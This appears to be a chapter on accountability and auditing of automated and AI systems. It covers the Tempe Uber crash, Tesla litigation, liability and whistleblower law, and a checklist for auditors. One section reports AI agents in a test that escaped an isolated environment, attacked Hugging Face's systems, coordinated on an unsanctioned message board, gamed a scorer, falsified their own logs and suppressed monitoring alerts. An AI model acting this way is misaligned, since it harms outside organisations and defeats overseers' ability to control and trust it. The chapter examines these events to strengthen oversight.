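The investigators could check the parties' accounts against other evidence. Vasquez said she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity. Police obtained the streaming records from the companies that provided the programmes. Data from Volvo's recorders let the NTSB check Uber's figures for the car's speed and movement.

Even raw evidence, such as the dashboard video, needed checking. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. But when police repeated the scene at the same hour, an officer driving the car could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. Without that test, outsiders might have cleared both the operator and Uber because of a poor camera.

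### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a corporation. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own, and that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

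Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) had already used the Tempe crash to illustrate how blame falls on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning to scapegoat the person. Soon after the crash, for example, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that charges against the backup driver were possible.

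Elish also discusses a case where the blame went to the manufacturer. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its screen showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so the technicians could not have known about the overdoses. The accidents also became public only after investigators had spent months tracing the fault. This suggests that a crumple zone is most likely when an accident is reported before anybody has investigated it, which is one reason to bring in outside investigators early.

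The opposing view is that supervisors have real duties and should answer for neglecting them. The prosecutor told the court, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Vasquez herself chose to play a television programme, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. If supervisors never faced consequences, an owner could hire careless supervisors, and conscientious supervisors would gain nothing by paying attention.

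Both views are partly right about Tempe. Vasquez could have watched the road, and she would have had enough time to act if she had. But the NTSB also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and only Uber could restore the second operator, review the videos or keep the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. Prosecuting her was defensible, but it did nothing to change Uber's decisions and was a poor substitute for holding the company to account.

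The *substitution test*, which the psychologist James Reason recommended for judging errors at work, helps to divide responsibility. The test is whether a comparable colleague in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. Planted-error tests can measure how likely that is. If 86% of people approve a planted dangerous command, as Anthropic's testers did, it makes little sense to punish someone for approving a real one. But if 19 out of 20 supervisors catch an error and the other was asleep, it is fair to ask why that person was asleep.

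Uber's infrequent checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year, so Vasquez was not the only one, but nobody knows how many others the checks missed. Because Uber never measured how its operators worked, it is in a weak position to argue that Vasquez was an exception.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had got out of a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

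Outsiders wanted OpenAI to release more details, and sooner. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days later because the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study.

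OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that this was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

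The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the alterations they noticed were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. Still, auditors now have to consider that the system, as well as the owner, may have edited the log.

The researchers checked whether their data was complete, much as an auditor could check the insurer's log. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

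| | NTSB in Tempe | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand evidence | Yes, by law | None |
| Scope | Set by the NTSB | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Records | Data from Uber, Volvo, police and phone services | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, all supplied by OpenAI |
| Interviews | The operator, her supervisor and other operators | Nine OpenAI researchers |
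| Publication | The NTSB decides | OpenAI could redact anything not public beyond the basic scope and terms |
| Money | Public funds | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing credits |
| Time | 20 months | Six days on site, with a report five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure |

OpenAI was more open than it had to be. It first planned to have the researchers on site for two days, then invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted it. Speed was also valuable, because other companies were running similar agents and could not wait 20 months for a warning.

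OpenAI still had a good deal of influence under this arrangement. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They also had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. They caught it making errors and describing malicious acts too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

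Their account of what the agents did is therefore fairly strong, but it can't show whether OpenAI was careless. The agreed scope left out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training. METR had argued that a full inquiry should trace such root causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

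Those omissions matter because there were earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI's technical report has sections on agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and on an outage that agents caused in early July. Nobody independent has published an assessment of how the company responded to either. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* proposed that the law require access like the NTSB's once an incident is severe enough. That seems right for incidents that harm outsiders, though a quick voluntary investigation could still come first.

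### Lawsuits and official inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people.

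According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

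The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the other remedies matter far more.

OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office about the 80 cases. The complaint also cites the company's published findings that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). To avoid discouraging such candour, a court could reduce the penalty when a company discloses promptly and fully, but not treat disclosure as a complete defence, since Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test.

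Other governments have started their own inquiries. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but most of the agents ran on a research model that the company had kept internal. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The AI Act may hinder these investigations because it exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market.

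### When an owner withholds evidence

A lawsuit can force an owner to hand over records, but only if the other side can show that they exist. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator.

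The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* asked Tesla for the data the car had recorded around the crash, and Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' expert recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent Tesla a copy soon after the crash. Tesla told the jury that it had made an honest mistake.

In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. In Tempe, by contrast, only the operator faced charges, though a criminal court can't divide responsibility the way a civil jury can. The verdict doesn't show how much the missing data influenced the damages.

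When a party in an American federal court loses electronic evidence it should have kept, the judge can take steps to repair the harm to the other side. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Intent is hard to prove, particularly when the owner also controls the records of who deleted what.

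The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids that difficulty. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems, and holds manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not negligent. A claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

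Suppose the hospital's scan-reading tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, and the patient suffers brain damage. Suppose also that the vendor has a list of scan types on which the tool does badly but refuses a court order to produce it. The court would then presume a defect unless the vendor proved there wasn't one. The patient would normally still have to show that the defect caused the injury, though courts can presume this too if the harm is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

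The directive also limits the crumple zone, because a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink when someone else, such as the radiologist, contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the hospital afterwards.

These rules cover only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so a customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim can't use them. They also apply only to evidence that the manufacturer still has. When the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, they will require owners to keep logs for at least six months, but an injured person generally has three years to sue. Much of the evidence could be deleted before then unless owners keep logs for longer or claimants act quickly.

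### Protecting whistleblowers

Auditors and courts often learn from someone inside the company which records to request. Five days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving division, warned executives by email that its test cars were routinely in accidents that caused damage, The Information reported later that year. An outside body with that email could have requested the accident log and the operator videos before Herzberg was killed.

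Speaking out can cost employees a lot of money. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel departing employees' vested equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them.

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who reads transcripts, or an engineer on another team who notices that a monitor is switched off, would have to rely on other laws. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, so it does little for those who report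 a dangerous but legal practice.

The EU's protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. They can report internally or to an authority, but the directive protects going to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report led to no action or the danger is imminent. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would give workers across the industry federal protection for reporting AI dangers as well as violations of the law.

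A whistleblower may be mistaken or see only part of the problem, so an auditor should treat a report as a lead to check. The insurer can give every employee and contractor the auditor's contact details and state in their contracts that confidentiality terms do not apply to what they tell the auditor.

### Questions for an owner

An auditor can begin with the questions below. The second column matters more, because an owner with something to hide can prepare good answers.

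| Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Can you find these 100 cases in your log? | Choose them from complaints, court files or another company's records |
| How often was the system wrong before anyone corrected it? | Recheck a random sample of its original outputs |
| What share of planted errors do supervisors catch, and at what false alarm rate? | Plant some errors that the owner has not seen |
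| Which safety functions have you switched off, and what replaced them? | Compare the settings in use with the supplier's defaults |
| When did you last watch supervisors at work? | Pick several shifts and review the recordings |
| Which version produced these results? | Match the test records to the version now running |
| Who outside the company helps the system do its work? | Compare invoices from contractors with the intervention log |
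| Which incidents did staff flag that you did not report? | Interview staff, contractors and recent leavers without a manager present |
| Whom did you discipline after the last incident, and who designed that person's job? | Ask how often colleagues make the same mistake |
| Could the system have altered its own records? | Compare them with a copy that it cannot reach |
| Who can end this audit or edit its findings? | Read the contract before starting work |

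The auditor should publish the questions that the owner declined to answer and the owner's reasons. Some refusals will be reasonable, for instance on security grounds. If the insurer also refuses to let the auditor choose the cases, customers should treat its error rate as the insurer's own claim, even if the system has an audit certificate.
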